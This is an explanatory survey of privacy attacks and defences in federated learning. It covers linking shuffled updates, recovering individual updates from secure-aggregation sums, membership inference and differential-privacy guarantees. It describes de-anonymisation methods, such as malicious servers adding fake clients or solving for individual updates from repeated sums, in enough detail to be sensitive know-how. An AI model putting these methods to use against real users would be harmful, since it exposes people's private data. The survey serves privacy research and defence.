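Recovered speech may also identify the sender directly. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) rebuilt 400 short recordings from gradients and tested them with a program that checks whether two recordings have the same speaker. The program matched 90% of the rebuilt recordings to the original speaker when the model had been given a detailed description of the sound's frequencies, but very few when it had been given a more condensed summary.

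### Linking updates that have no names

An attacker who knows nobody's data can still try to work out which updates came from the same phone. A shuffler is meant to prevent this by mixing up each round's updates. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) tried to reverse the shuffling by comparing the updates' contents.

They measured how similar two updates a and b are by cosine similarity,

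a·b / (|a| |b|),

which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two updates from the same person should point in similar directions because, in the layers the researchers used, the gradient is the error multiplied by the layer's input, and a person who keeps writing about the same subjects keeps producing similar inputs.

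The attack pairs each update in one round with one in the next, so that the total similarity of all the pairs is as large as possible. Here is an invented example with three phones:

| | Round 2, update X | Round 2, update Y | Round 2, update Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, update A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Round 1, update B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Round 1, update C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A and B are both most similar to X. If A is paired with X, B is left with Y, and the total similarity, including C paired with Z, is 1.9. Pairing A with Y and B with X instead raises the total to 2.3, so the attack uses those pairs. It then links round 2 to round 3 in the same way, and so on, to build a chain of updates for each phone.

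The researchers tested this on a small language model over ten rounds. In one test, each of 20 clients had posts from a single internet discussion group. In another, the clients were 70 people who had taken part in written dialogues. The researchers measured purity, the fraction of all updates that came from the most common client in their chain. Purity was 1.000 for the 20 groups, so every chain contained updates from only one client. For the 70 people it was 0.497, compared with 0.148 for random grouping. In a typical chain of ten updates, about five came from the same person.

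The perfect result is due in large part to how the researchers divided the data. A client that writes only about hockey or only about cryptography is far more consistent than a person who writes about family, work and dinner in one evening. The 70 dialogue partners are closer to real users, though they too were the most active people in their dataset.

The shared model also hardly changed between rounds, so a client with the same kind of data would return almost the same update each time. The researchers multiplied each round's average update by a server learning rate of one millionth for the discussion groups and one ten-millionth for the dialogues. Federated averaging, as McMahan and colleagues introduced it, applies the whole average. Raising the rate to one ten-thousandth lowered purity for the 20 groups from 1.000 to 0.530. Xu and colleagues point out that many systems reduce the rate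 towards the end of training, so linking could become easier then.

Two other studies found different patterns over the course of training. Nguyen and colleagues found speakers harder to recognise in later rounds, while Orekondy and colleagues found that the stage of training made little difference. The three studies used different models and attacks, so none of these patterns is a safe basis for deciding when updates need protection.

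Every client in the linking experiment also took part in every round. If the server picks a random subset each time, as it does with phones, many clients in one round will be absent from the next, and a method that pairs every update will make false links. The researchers expect methods that group updates without pairing them to be less affected, but their best method of that kind reached a purity of 0.245 for the 20 groups, little better than the 0.206 for random grouping.

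Linking is therefore a smaller threat to the largest phone systems, where a phone may take part only once in a training task, leaving no series to link. It also adds little in a federation of named hospitals, where the server already knows who sent each update. It matters most when a moderate number of clients take part repeatedly and rely on a shuffler for anonymity. A shuffler would poorly protect specialist clinics that used it to hide which clinic sent each update, because a children's hospital and a cancer center differ in much the same way as two discussion groups do.

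### Why one named update exposes the whole series

Once an attacker has linked a phone's updates, identifying the sender of one identifies the sender of them all. This might be possible because the phone once connected without the shuffler, or because one batch contained a message with a signature. Xu and colleagues give the example of a name, a home address and a phone number that appear in different batches. Separately, these may not be enough to identify the sender, but together they make a record like those in Sweeney's hospital file.

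AOL made a similar mistake in 2006 when it published search logs with a number in place of each user's name. Orekondy and colleagues cite this case alongside the hospital and Netflix ones. The numbers kept each person's searches together, so reporters at The New York Times were able to identify user 4417749 by reading hers. A shuffler is supposed to remove any such number from updates, but if an attacker successfully links a user's updates, they are grouped together again.

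A series of linked updates also gives the attacker more chances to identify the sender. If each update had an independent 5% chance of revealing the sender, ten would raise the chance to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The real increase would be smaller, because updates from the same phone tend to be revealing or unrevealing together. But the attacker can also average the series, which reduces random variation and makes the person's habits easier to detect.

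False links cause a different kind of harm. Purity was about 0.5 for the dialogue partners, so about half the updates in a typical chain came from other people. An attacker who identified the sender of one update and assumed the same person sent the rest would attribute other people's secrets to that person.

### Hiding who sent the message

Someone watching the network may be able to tell who sent an update without reading it. In decentralised federated learning, there is no server, and clients send updates to one another. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32 such clients and an observer who could see when messages travelled and between whom. When clients sent their updates directly, the observer identified the correct sender 99% of the time.

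Their system hides the sender in several ways:

1. Each client cuts its update into pieces and encrypts them so that they all look alike.
2. Every piece takes its own route through other clients. Each client on the route can read only the next address.
3. Clients add dummy messages, shuffle everything they are about to send and wait a random time before sending it.

With all of these protections in place, the observer was right 8% of the time, the same as guessing. The relays mattered most. When pieces could travel only a single hop, the observer was right every time. The protections also lengthened a round from 6.3 seconds to 40.5 and increased the data each client sent per round from 12 megabytes to about 60.

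Whoever receives the pieces can still decrypt and read them, so Feng and colleagues also tested a curious recipient. The recipient started with a complete update from the first round as a reference and tried to identify the senders of later updates by cosine similarity. When clients had clearly different data, the recipient was right 95% to 99% of the time, even though the network concealed every sender. This is direct evidence that one known update can expose later ones, although the test used a small image model.

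When the data were nearly even, the recipient was still right about 44% of the time, whereas even data in the PIPA control reduced that attack's accuracy almost to chance. The slight unevenness may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that each client in the 2026 test kept the same data from round to round, so the chance part s_k was much the same in the first update and the later ones. It therefore helped identify the sender instead of making the match harder.

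With very uneven data, sending only a tenth of each update reduced the recipient's accuracy in matching updates to senders from 97% to 52%. But the recipient could still group pieces by sender with 78% accuracy, without identifying who the senders were.

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *AnoFel*, try to hide whether a person took part. They argue that this can be the most sensitive fact, because joining a study of a rare disease or of sexual abuse suggests that the person is a patient or a victim. In their system, a client first posts a sealed commitment to its dataset on a public board. When it sends an update, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender is one of the registered clients without showing which one. The client adds noise to the update and encrypts it, and a committee of separate parties decrypts only the sum.

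The AnoFel paper defines anonymity with a game. An attacker who controls the server picks two honest clients, and the system secretly has one of them train. The attacker sees all the messages and the new shared model, then guesses which client trained. The system passes if no practical attacker can be right noticeably more than half the time. The paper proves that AnoFel passes as long as at least two honest clients take part in every round. With 512 clients and a small model for recognising handwritten digits, each round took a client 3.2 seconds.

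In the game, the attacker may choose the two clients but doesn't know what data they have, which is the knowledge that matters most here. The designers leave it out because, they reason, someone who knows a patient's dataset already knows that the person is ill, so there is nothing left to hide. But the attacker in the photograph experiments had other pictures by the same people and did not know what was on their phones. An attacker who knew that one client was much more unusual than the other might see the difference in the sum, particularly if few others took part. The cryptography can't prevent that, so the protection has to come from the added noise.

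### Disguising the update itself

Since the attack depends on uneven data, clients can try to make their data less distinctive. Orekondy and colleagues had each phone add pictures or text from a public collection before training. This worked better when each phone added examples of one randomly chosen topic. For example, a car enthusiast's phone might add pictures of sport.

On OpenImages, adding half as many examples as the phone already had cut the attack's score by 75%. Adding examples on mixed topics cut it by 45%. The shared model was no less accurate, and sometimes slightly more accurate, because it had more data. In the best case, the method reduced the attack by 95%. But a 75% cut to a score of 53.7 leaves about 13, still more than 40 times chance.

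The method might also make linking easier, because each phone picks its false topic before training and keeps it throughout. Someone looking for the car enthusiast would be misled, but a server that compares updates across rounds could detect the same unusual mixture of cars and sport every time. Changing the topic every round might avoid this, though the real habits would then be the only constant part of the updates. The researchers tested their defence only against an attacker who matches updates to known people.

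In the same experiments, adding random noise to updates made the shared model much worse and improved privacy only slightly. The researchers attribute this to having only a few hundred people, since noise works better when it averages out over thousands.

Xu and colleagues had more success with noise, but the results varied widely. Each client first clipped the gradient of every message, meaning that it shrank any gradient above a set size limit, and then added noise in proportion to that limit. This is a form of differential privacy. Here are the purity scores with 20 clients in both tests:

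| Protection | Discussion groups | Dialogue partners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Clipping at 50, no noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clipping at 50, with noise | 0.220 | 0.910 |
| Clipping at 100, with twice as much noise | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Random grouping | 0.206 | 0.206 |

Clipping alone made the dialogue partners perfectly linkable. Without it, a few messages with very large gradients probably obscured each person's usual way of writing. With clipping, noise that reduced the attack's success on the discussion groups almost to chance hardly protected the dialogue partners. A designer who tested only on the discussion groups would have wrongly concluded that the noise was enough.

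For the dialogue partners, both rows with noise have the same privacy parameter, an epsilon of about 3.1, yet one allows nearly perfect linking and the other almost none. Epsilon here limits how much any single message can change the update. This guarantee doesn't cover what all of a person's messages reveal together, which is what the attack uses. A guarantee for each person requires a limit on each client's entire contribution.

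The noise also slowed training. At the noise level in the table, the model needed about three times as many rounds, and each round took about four times as long. With 50% more noise, the model began to get worse after 500 rounds.

### From hundreds of candidates to half a million

Picking one person out of 327 takes 8.4 bits, and picking one out of the 480,189 in the Netflix file takes 18.9. Even a perfect score on OpenImages would not show that an update contains the additional 10.5 bits needed to identify someone in a group the size of that file.

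The OpenImages results allow a rough estimate of how the attack would perform in a larger pool. With the random split, the right person came first for 51.9% of updates and among the first five for 77.9%. So between one and four wrong people ranked above the right one for 26.0% of updates, and at least five did for the other 22.1%, which gives an average of at least 1.4 out of 326 wrong candidates. If the same proportion held in a pool the size of Netflix's, an average of at least 2,000 wrong people would rank above the right one. A few people with very unusual photographs might still come first, but the attack would fail for most people.

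Narayanan and Shmatikov, by contrast, singled out 99% of subscribers in the full Netflix file, but they used facts taken from the released records. The attacker in the photograph tests had a harder task, recognising people from separate pictures. Still, nobody has shown that updates identify people on a scale close to that of the Netflix file.

The people in these tests were also easier to recognise than most. The tests included only photographers with at least 100 pictures in PIPA or 500 in OpenImages, bloggers with at least 1,000 posts, and reviewers with at least 500 reviews. People who publish that much probably have more pronounced habits than the average phone owner, and they give the attacker more data.

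A less important criticism of the experiment is that the attacker's reference devices took part in the same training run as the phones, so their updates also helped shape the shared model. A server that added such devices would be interfering with the training and would no longer be merely curious. But it could get nearly the same references by training on the known data separately, as the attacker in the second speech study did.

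A real attacker may also have far fewer phones to choose from than the whole population. A shuffler hides which update came from which phone, but someone may still see which phones connected in a round. A round usually includes 50 to 5,000 phones, so matching an update to its phone takes 5.6 to 12.3 bits of information. The lower part of that range is well within what the experiments covered. The attacker would need known data about the people in that round, which a company that runs both the training and a photo service might have.

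All of these attacks on an update's contents require seeing one client's contribution separately from the others. If the server receives only the sum of many updates, it has to look for one person's habits among those of the whole group.

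## What adding updates together hides

In secure aggregation, each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before sending it. The masks cancel out when the server adds everything up, so the server learns only the sum of the updates.

Suppose phones A, B and C have one-number updates of 4, 9 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99: 37 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12, so C's result of 2 − 58 − 81 = −137 becomes 63.

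| Phone | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 37 + 58 | 99 |
| B | 9 | − 37 + 81 | 53 |
| C | 2 | − 58 − 81 | 63 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 215, which wraps around to 15 |

Whatever A's update was, the server was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 99, so it can't learn anything about the 4 from the 99. A real client masks every entry of its update. If a phone loses its connection partway through, its masks no longer cancel, so the phones also exchange backup information that lets the server remove the masks that didn't cancel.

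This defeats direct matching. A classifier that knows someone's photographs cannot recognise that person's update once the masks have turned it into random numbers, and comparing masked updates from two rounds is equally useless. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, write the guarantee as

I(masked updates; updates | sum, z) = 0,

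where z is whatever the server has learned from clients that cooperate with it. In other words, someone who already has the sum learns nothing more from the masked messages. The guarantee does not limit what the sum itself reveals. Clients that cooperate with the server can also subtract their own updates. If A and C do so, 15 − 4 − 2 leaves B's 9.

### What the server still learns

The server gets one sum per round and uses it to calculate the new model. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) point out in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* that the server usually also knows who took part because it chose them.

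A sum of updates can still reveal words that users typed. In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, Suliman, Leith and Halimi studied the type of model that predicts the next word in Gboard. The model has a bias for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. The gradient entry for that bias is roughly the number of times the model expected the word minus the number of times the user typed it, so a negative entry means that someone typed the word. This remains true when the server adds up many phones' gradients, and they found that aggregation hardly weakened their attack to recover the words. When they removed the biases, including more phones did make the attack less accurate.

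They conclude that secure aggregation seems to add no privacy to a model with these biases. This goes too far, because the sum doesn't show which phone the word came from. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) quotes the protocol's designers as promising only that the server may learn that someone in the group wrote a word, "but not which users".

Suliman and colleagues also intercepted the messages a Google phone sent while running Gboard. The app reported its federated learning activity to Google along with identifiers for the device. Google could use these reports to work out whether a particular person had taken part, though the researchers did not show that it does.

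### Finding one person in an average

Genetic researchers once thought it safe to publish averages. Studies reported what share of their participants' DNA had each variant, partly to avoid releasing individual data. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use these averages to tell whether that person was in the study, a technique called membership inference.

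Their test uses hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA differs. At place j, let Y_j be the frequency of a variant in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies. Let M_j be its frequency in the study and P_j its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test calculates

D_j = |Y_j − P_j| − |Y_j − M_j|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. It then combines all s places into

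T = (average of D_j) / (standard deviation of D_j / √s).

For someone who wasn't in the study, T should be near zero.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, and one of a study's 100 participants has two copies. That person raises the study's expected frequency to 0.505. Chance alone would typically move it by about 0.035, so a single place reveals almost nothing about whether they took part. But with 10,000 such independent places, T is about 0.005/(0.035/100), or 14, which is far too large to be chance. With N participants, the shift shrinks as 1/N and the chance variation as 1/√N. For s places, T is therefore roughly proportional to √(s/N), so publishing more places can cancel the protection of a larger study.

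Homer and colleagues tested this on laboratory mixtures of DNA. They identified everyone in every mixture of more than 40 people, with no false positives. In one mixture, 41 people together contributed 5% of the DNA, or about 0.12% each. They could separate people as well with 50,000 places in the genome as with 500,000.

The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such averages from its public databases and requiring researchers to apply for access. It relaxed this rule for most studies in 2018.

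Published statistics can also reveal individual values through subtraction. If a clinic reports that its four patients have an average age of 50 and that the three women average 46, the man must be 62. The US Census Bureau combined many such statistics from its published 2010 census tables to reconstruct individual records, many of them accurate.

### Taking repeated sums apart

A server in federated learning also gets many overlapping totals. Suppose three clients send the same number every time they take part, and a different pair takes part in each round:

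A + B = 7, B + C = 14, A + C = 11.

Adding all three equations counts each client's update twice, so A + B + C is half the total, or 16. Subtracting each equation from this sum gives A = 2, B = 5 and C = 9, so the server can recover all three updates even though the masks worked in every round.

The server can separate the clients' updates only if the groups differ between rounds and each client's update stays similar from round to round. If all three clients took part every time, the server would see a total of 16 in every round and could never separate their updates.

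Lam and colleagues developed an attack for a server that doesn't know who took part in which round. It relies on device analytics, which companies collect to check that training isn't draining people's batteries:

1. The server keeps the shared model fixed for many rounds, so that each client sends a similar update every time.
2. It represents the unknown attendance as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each round and a column for each client.
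3. From the analytics, it learns how often each client trained in, say, every ten rounds.
4. For each client, a program searches for a column that agrees with these counts and with the sums. The history of any one weight across the rounds is a mixture of the clients' attendance columns, so very few wrong columns fit.
5. With the table complete, the server solves for each client's average update, as in the example with A, B and C.

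The researchers first tested this on artificial updates from 16 to 1,024 clients, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round. Given enough rounds, up to a limit of 2,048, the attack recovered the whole table in all 30 trials. There must be at least as many rounds as clients, because otherwise there are too few equations.

They then used real updates to an image model from 100 clients over 200 rounds, with about ten clients per round. They varied how the clients trained, and the attack recovered the full table in 112 of 126 settings. It did worst, recovering 6%, in a setting where each client trained on a different random nine-tenths of its data each time.

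Once the server has separated the updates, it can try gradient inversion on each client. Reconstructions from 100 clients' separated updates scored 18.6 on PSNR, a measure of image quality where higher is better, compared with 13.3 from an unseparated sum of ten updates. They also scored higher than reconstructions from one client's single update (16.0), probably because averaging over many rounds removed some of the random variation.

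The weakest assumption is that the model stays fixed. Training stops if the server doesn't update the model for 200 rounds, and a client that compared the weights it received would detect this. In normal training, the model and the updates change every round. But a server that chose the participants already has the attendance table, so it can skip the hardest part of the attack.

### Trails of visits and trails of rounds

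Attendance patterns identified people long before federated learning existed. *Re-Identification of DNA through an Automated Linkage Process* (Malin and Sweeney, 2001) describes an attack on DNA sequences that hospitals share without names. If a person's DNA appears in the databases of hospitals 1 and 3 but not hospital 2, that pattern is the person's trail. Public discharge records also omit names, but they show which hospitals treated each patient, along with the patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. If only one patient with a given disease has the same trail, the attacker can link those details to the DNA and use them to look up the patient's name on a voter list.

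Malin and Sweeney applied this to eight genetic diseases in Illinois from 1990 to 1997. They linked 33% of 1,146 patients with cystic fibrosis, 50% of 426 with Huntington's disease and all four with Refsum's syndrome. Across all 10,886 patients, they linked about 41%. The share was highest where there were few patients per hospital.

Because few hospitals had such DNA databases at the time, a real attacker would have found gaps in the trails. The study's only real data seem to have been the discharge records, so its percentages measure how distinctive the trails would be if every hospital sequenced every patient it treated.

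In Lam and colleagues' attack, a client's trail is the set of training rounds it took part in, rather than the set of hospitals a patient visited. H hospitals allow at most 2^H − 1 different trails, so three hospitals allow only seven. Two hundred rounds allow more than 10^60, so two clients that take part regularly will almost never share a trail. A phone that takes part once has the same trail as every other phone that took part only in that round.

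### Asking one question about every client

An attacker can test whether a client has a particular record without seeing the client's whole update. Kerkouche and colleagues train a detector that scores each update with a weighted sum of its entries. The score tends to be higher if the record was in the training data. Because the score is a weighted sum, scoring the total of the clients' updates gives the total of their scores. The server can therefore score each round's total and solve for the individual scores.

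Suppose the totals from three rounds score 7, 14 and 11, and a score above 8 suggests that a client has the record. Solving the equations gives 2 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, so C probably has it. The server has to find only one number per client instead of thousands, which makes the attack less sensitive to changes in the updates. The attack also lets the model train normally, so clients have no misbehaviour to detect.

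The researchers simulated 50 clients, five of which had the target image. Ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image with the share of clients with the image that the attack flagged. Flagging every client would score 0.18. On handwritten digits, the attack scored 0.86, roughly equivalent to finding four of the five clients with at most one false alarm.

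Each client had only 10 to 50 images, and the attack became less accurate as clients had more. It also needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients. In a related test to find clients sabotaging the model, a simpler version of the method scored 0.83 with 50 clients and 0.24 with 200. Membership inference declined similarly. The attack is therefore a serious concern for a few dozen clients that train together for a long time, but not for millions of phones.

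### Was this patient in the federation?

Someone who has only the finished model can still try membership inference. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that try to infer whether any member of a federation trained on a given person's data. The attacker has other examples of that person's data, such as different samples of the same handwriting, and measures the model's loss on them. If the loss is unusually low, the person's data was probably used in training.

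The researchers spread handwriting from 1,750 people across 16 simulated organisations and left another 1,750 people out. The attack correctly identified whether a person had been included 82% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83. Answering "yes" for everyone would give an F1 score of 0.67. To set the threshold, the attacker had to know whether a few other people had been included, and knowing this about five people was enough for a fairly accurate attack. On lines spoken by Shakespeare's characters, the attack did no better than guessing. The model was predicting the next letter, and the characters use letters in much the same way.

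Secure aggregation can't prevent this attack, because the attack uses the model that the federation was set up to train. Suri and colleagues found that the federated model leaked about as much as one trained on all the data in one place.

As with linkage attacks, most positive results can be wrong when few of the people tested are in the data. The reported figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 24% of people who were not in the data. If 100 of 10,000 people were in a cancer federation, the attack would find 89 of them and falsely flag about 2,300 others. But an employer who already suspected that one employee had cancer could treat a positive result as further evidence.

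### How much a larger group helps

Elkordy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the sums reveal about one client's data, on average:

leakage ≤ T × [C d* / ((N − 1)B) + (d*/2) log(N/(N − 1))].

Here T is the number of rounds the client joins, N is the number of clients in each round, B is the batch size, C is a constant, and d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink approximately as 1/N, so doubling N roughly halves the limit. The limit doubles if the client joins twice as many rounds.

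In experiments on small colour photographs with more than 20 clients, the sum of their updates revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch. When clients trained on all their data before sending an update, the sum revealed less than 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset. But the researchers estimated that 1,000 photographs contain about 1.4 million bits of information, and 0.1% of that is 1,400 bits, far more than the 33 needed to single out one phone among ten billion. Most of the leaked bits may have nothing to do with anyone's identity, but the low percentage alone doesn't rule out identification.

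An average can also hide one badly exposed client. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) gives an example in which three clients have zeros in the last quarter of their updates and a fourth does not, so the last quarter of the sum is exactly the fourth client's. This would happen if the model had a separate row of weights for each word and only one phone in a round trained on the word "biopsy". The researchers prove that a sum can give a worst-case privacy guarantee only if the other clients' updates can vary in every direction that one client's can. They conclude that this condition is very unlikely to hold in practice, particularly for large models.

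Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the worst case. They gave the server two candidate updates, and it had to identify from one round's sum which one a client had sent. With 60 to 90 clients and a model of only 210 weights, the server could keep the chance of mistaking either update for the other down to about 0.5%. With a model of 7,850 weights, the error rates were even lower.

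They explain this with the same trade-off that made Homer and colleagues' test work. The other clients' updates act as noise, which hides one client's contribution to any single weight, but the server can combine the evidence from all d weights. For n other clients, the distance between the two most different candidates, measured against the noise, is at least about

Δ = 2√(d/n).

If Δ is 1, the server is wrong about 31% of the time. Keeping Δ that low requires n = 4d clients, which is 840 for the small model and about 20 million for a language model with five million weights. Even the largest phone systems combine only a few thousand updates per round.

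This is a demanding standard because the server already has two complete candidate updates, which the researchers chose from thousands to be as different as possible, and needs to learn only one bit. A single patient's record would usually change a hospital's update by much less than the difference between those two candidates. The formula also assumes that a client could send any update up to a certain size, whereas real updates are more alike. The experiment is strong evidence against a general guarantee, but it does not show that a server could identify most people from a sum of updates.

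Other recent work also treats secure aggregation as only part of the protection. *Lotto* (2024) warns that client data can still leak through the sums. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for biomedical federations, relies on secure aggregation and tests which conditions "appear sufficiently safe in practice". Such tests are useful but rule out only the attacks the researchers tried.

### What the protection depends on

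Secure aggregation works best with large groups chosen at random. With a million phones and 1,000 in each round, a server would need at least a million rounds to solve for every phone's update. By then the model and the data would have changed many times, so each phone's updates would no longer be similar enough from one round to the next to separate.

A minimum group size prevents the server from requesting the "sum" of a single phone's update. The server could still learn about one phone's update by subtraction if it can run one round with 1,000 phones and another with 999 of the same phones. Random selection makes such a pair of groups extremely unlikely, but the server normally does the selecting. *Lotto* secures the selection against a dishonest server.

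Suliman and colleagues point out that users also have to trust the server not to add fake phones. A server could group one real phone with 999 fake ones, whose updates it knows, and subtract those from the sum to get the real one's update. A malicious server can also change the model so that one phone's update is much larger than the others in the sum.

Trusted hardware can stop a server from cheating, because it runs only approved software and can prove to a phone which software that is. The software could then withhold sums from small groups. Kerkouche and colleagues describe another protection against cheating, in which the server has to prove cryptographically that it followed the training procedure. Neither measure stops the attacks by Kerkouche and colleagues and by Suri and colleagues, which work when the server follows every rule.

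Suliman and colleagues ask why users who trust a server this much don't just send it their raw data and trust it to delete the data after training. This is a reasonable question about a malicious server, but they underestimate how much secure aggregation helps when the server is honest. The server never has the individual updates, so nobody can steal them from it later or order the company to hand them over, and the company couldn't recover them from the masked messages alone if it changed its mind after training.

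### Millions of phones and five hospitals

A federation of five hospitals has few of these advantages. If each hospital joins 100 rounds and a phone joins one round with 999 other phones, Elkordy and colleagues' upper limit on leakage is more than 20,000 times higher for the hospital, given the same model and batch size. This compares limits rather than actual leakage, and the formula assumes that all clients have similar data, but a children's hospital and a cancer center have different data.

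If all five hospitals take part in every round, the server can't separate their updates by algebra, because every sum contains the same five. But if one hospital misses a round and returns for the next, the server can subtract the first round's sum from the second. If the other four send similar updates both times, the difference is approximately the returning hospital's update. Each hospital can also subtract its own contribution from the combined change, which leaves the sum of the other four.

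Even when secure aggregation works, it protects patients less than it protects phone owners. It hides which hospital contributed what, but the sum still contains information about the hospitals' patients, and a patient with a very rare disease may be the only one in all five hospitals who affects certain weights. Adding noise could hide that patient, but Kerkouche and colleagues note that small federations are often reluctant to use it because it damages the model.

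## What differential privacy guarantees against outside knowledge

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output, whatever an attacker knows. The data holder therefore doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows, as they do with k-anonymity. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) discusses the Weld and Netflix cases and says that differential privacy "neutralizes linkage attacks". If Netflix had released its data this way, the output would have been almost as likely without any given subscriber's data. Comparing the output with IMDb would then have revealed little more about that subscriber than about someone who was never in the dataset.

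### Epsilon and delta

The definition compares two datasets, x and y, that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the person's data as without. Suppose an attacker sees the output and wants to know whether someone took part. By Bayes' rule,

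odds afterwards ≤ odds beforehand × e^ε.

An attacker who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person took part starts with odds of 1 to 999. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.7 to 999, a probability of about 0.27%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 999, or about 75%. A colleague who starts at 50% could reach 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

Voter lists, newspaper stories and gossip all affect an attacker's odds before seeing the output. They can't change e^ε, the maximum factor by which the output can change those odds, even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. A real attacker may learn much less than this limit allows.

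The δ term lets the limit fail with a small probability. A procedure that published each person's complete record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 patients and δ = 1/100,000, it would expose one patient on average. δ therefore has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

Neither removing fields nor releasing an exact sum can satisfy the definition. Dwork and Roth show that any useful procedure must use randomness. Otherwise, two datasets that differ in only one row would somewhere give different outputs, and an attacker who knows all the other rows could work out that row.

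### Clipping and noise in a federated round

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google adapted federated averaging. In its simplest form, a round works like this:

1. Each client computes its update Δ_k as usual.
2. The client clips the update, multiplying it by min(1, C/|Δ_k|), so that its length is at most C.
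3. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.
4. The server divides the result by the number of clients and uses it to change the model.

For British English, Google used 6,500 phones per round, with z = 7 and a clipping limit of about 5. One phone could change the sum by at most about 5 in total, while the noise in each entry had a standard deviation of about 35. Dividing the sum by 6,500 reduced that standard deviation to about 0.005, small enough for the model to learn habits common to many users.

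This also solves the problem with exact sums, which were unsafe because a server could combine weak evidence from thousands of weights. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, so no combination of weights can make one client's contribution to a round larger than 1/z of the noise, or a seventh in this case.

Google's production algorithm, DP-FTRL, adds noise to one gradient and subtracts the same noise from a later one, instead of adding fresh noise each round (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*). Some of the noise therefore cancels during training, which makes the model more accurate.

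An attacker can't weaken the guarantee by processing the output. Let f be anything the attacker does with it, such as gradient inversion followed by a search of a voter list. For any set S of results, let T be the set of outputs that f turns into S. Then

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(y) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε Pr[f(M(y)) ∈ S] + δ.

Anything an attacker computes from a differentially private output has the same ε and δ as that output. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker has no other access to the original data.

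### Conclusions that don't depend on one person

Dwork and Roth give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premium, whether or not he was in the study. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

A federated model could have the same effect. If hospitals train a model to detect early heart disease in chest X-rays, anyone who has a patient's X-ray can use the model to learn something about that patient's heart, whether or not the patient's records helped train it. A guarantee for each patient also does not prevent the server from learning facts about a whole hospital, such as that it treats an unusual number of overdoses.

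### One record, one patient or one hospital

The definition depends on what counts as one person's data. Many systems protect a single training example, such as one hospital visit or, in the linking experiment, one message. McMahan and Thakurta warn that this may be too weak when people contribute many examples. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) says that Google instead protects all the examples from each user. In practice the unit is a device, so someone with two phones gets less protection.

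Under Dwork and Roth's rule for groups of k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k e^((k−1)ε) δ. Suppose a hospital protects each visit with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−10. For a patient with 20 visits, the guarantee weakens to ε = 20 and δ = 0.36, which is practically no protection.

A guarantee for each hospital covers everything the hospital contributes, including all the records of a patient treated only there. For a patient treated at three hospitals, ε is up to three times as large. The noise must be strong enough to hide a whole hospital's data, which may be a fifth of the total.

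Patients need a guarantee that covers all of their records together. Hospitals would find this hard to provide jointly, because they would first have to work out which records belong to the same person, and may need to share identifying details to do so.

### Who sees the updates before the noise

A stated epsilon limits only what people can learn from the noisy output. Xu and colleagues say their guarantee assumes a trusted service provider, so their epsilon limits what another phone or an outsider can learn from the models, but not what Google's server could learn from the updates it receives.

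Clients can add all the noise themselves before sending their updates, which *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) calls local differential privacy. They then don't have to trust the server, but each client must add enough noise to hide its own update. With n clients, the sum contains √n times as much noise as a trusted server would add, or about 81 times as much for 6,500 phones.

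*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes a compromise that Google uses for Android's Smart Text Selection feature. Each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy sum. A malicious server could still get around this protection by adding fake phones that leave out their share of the noise.

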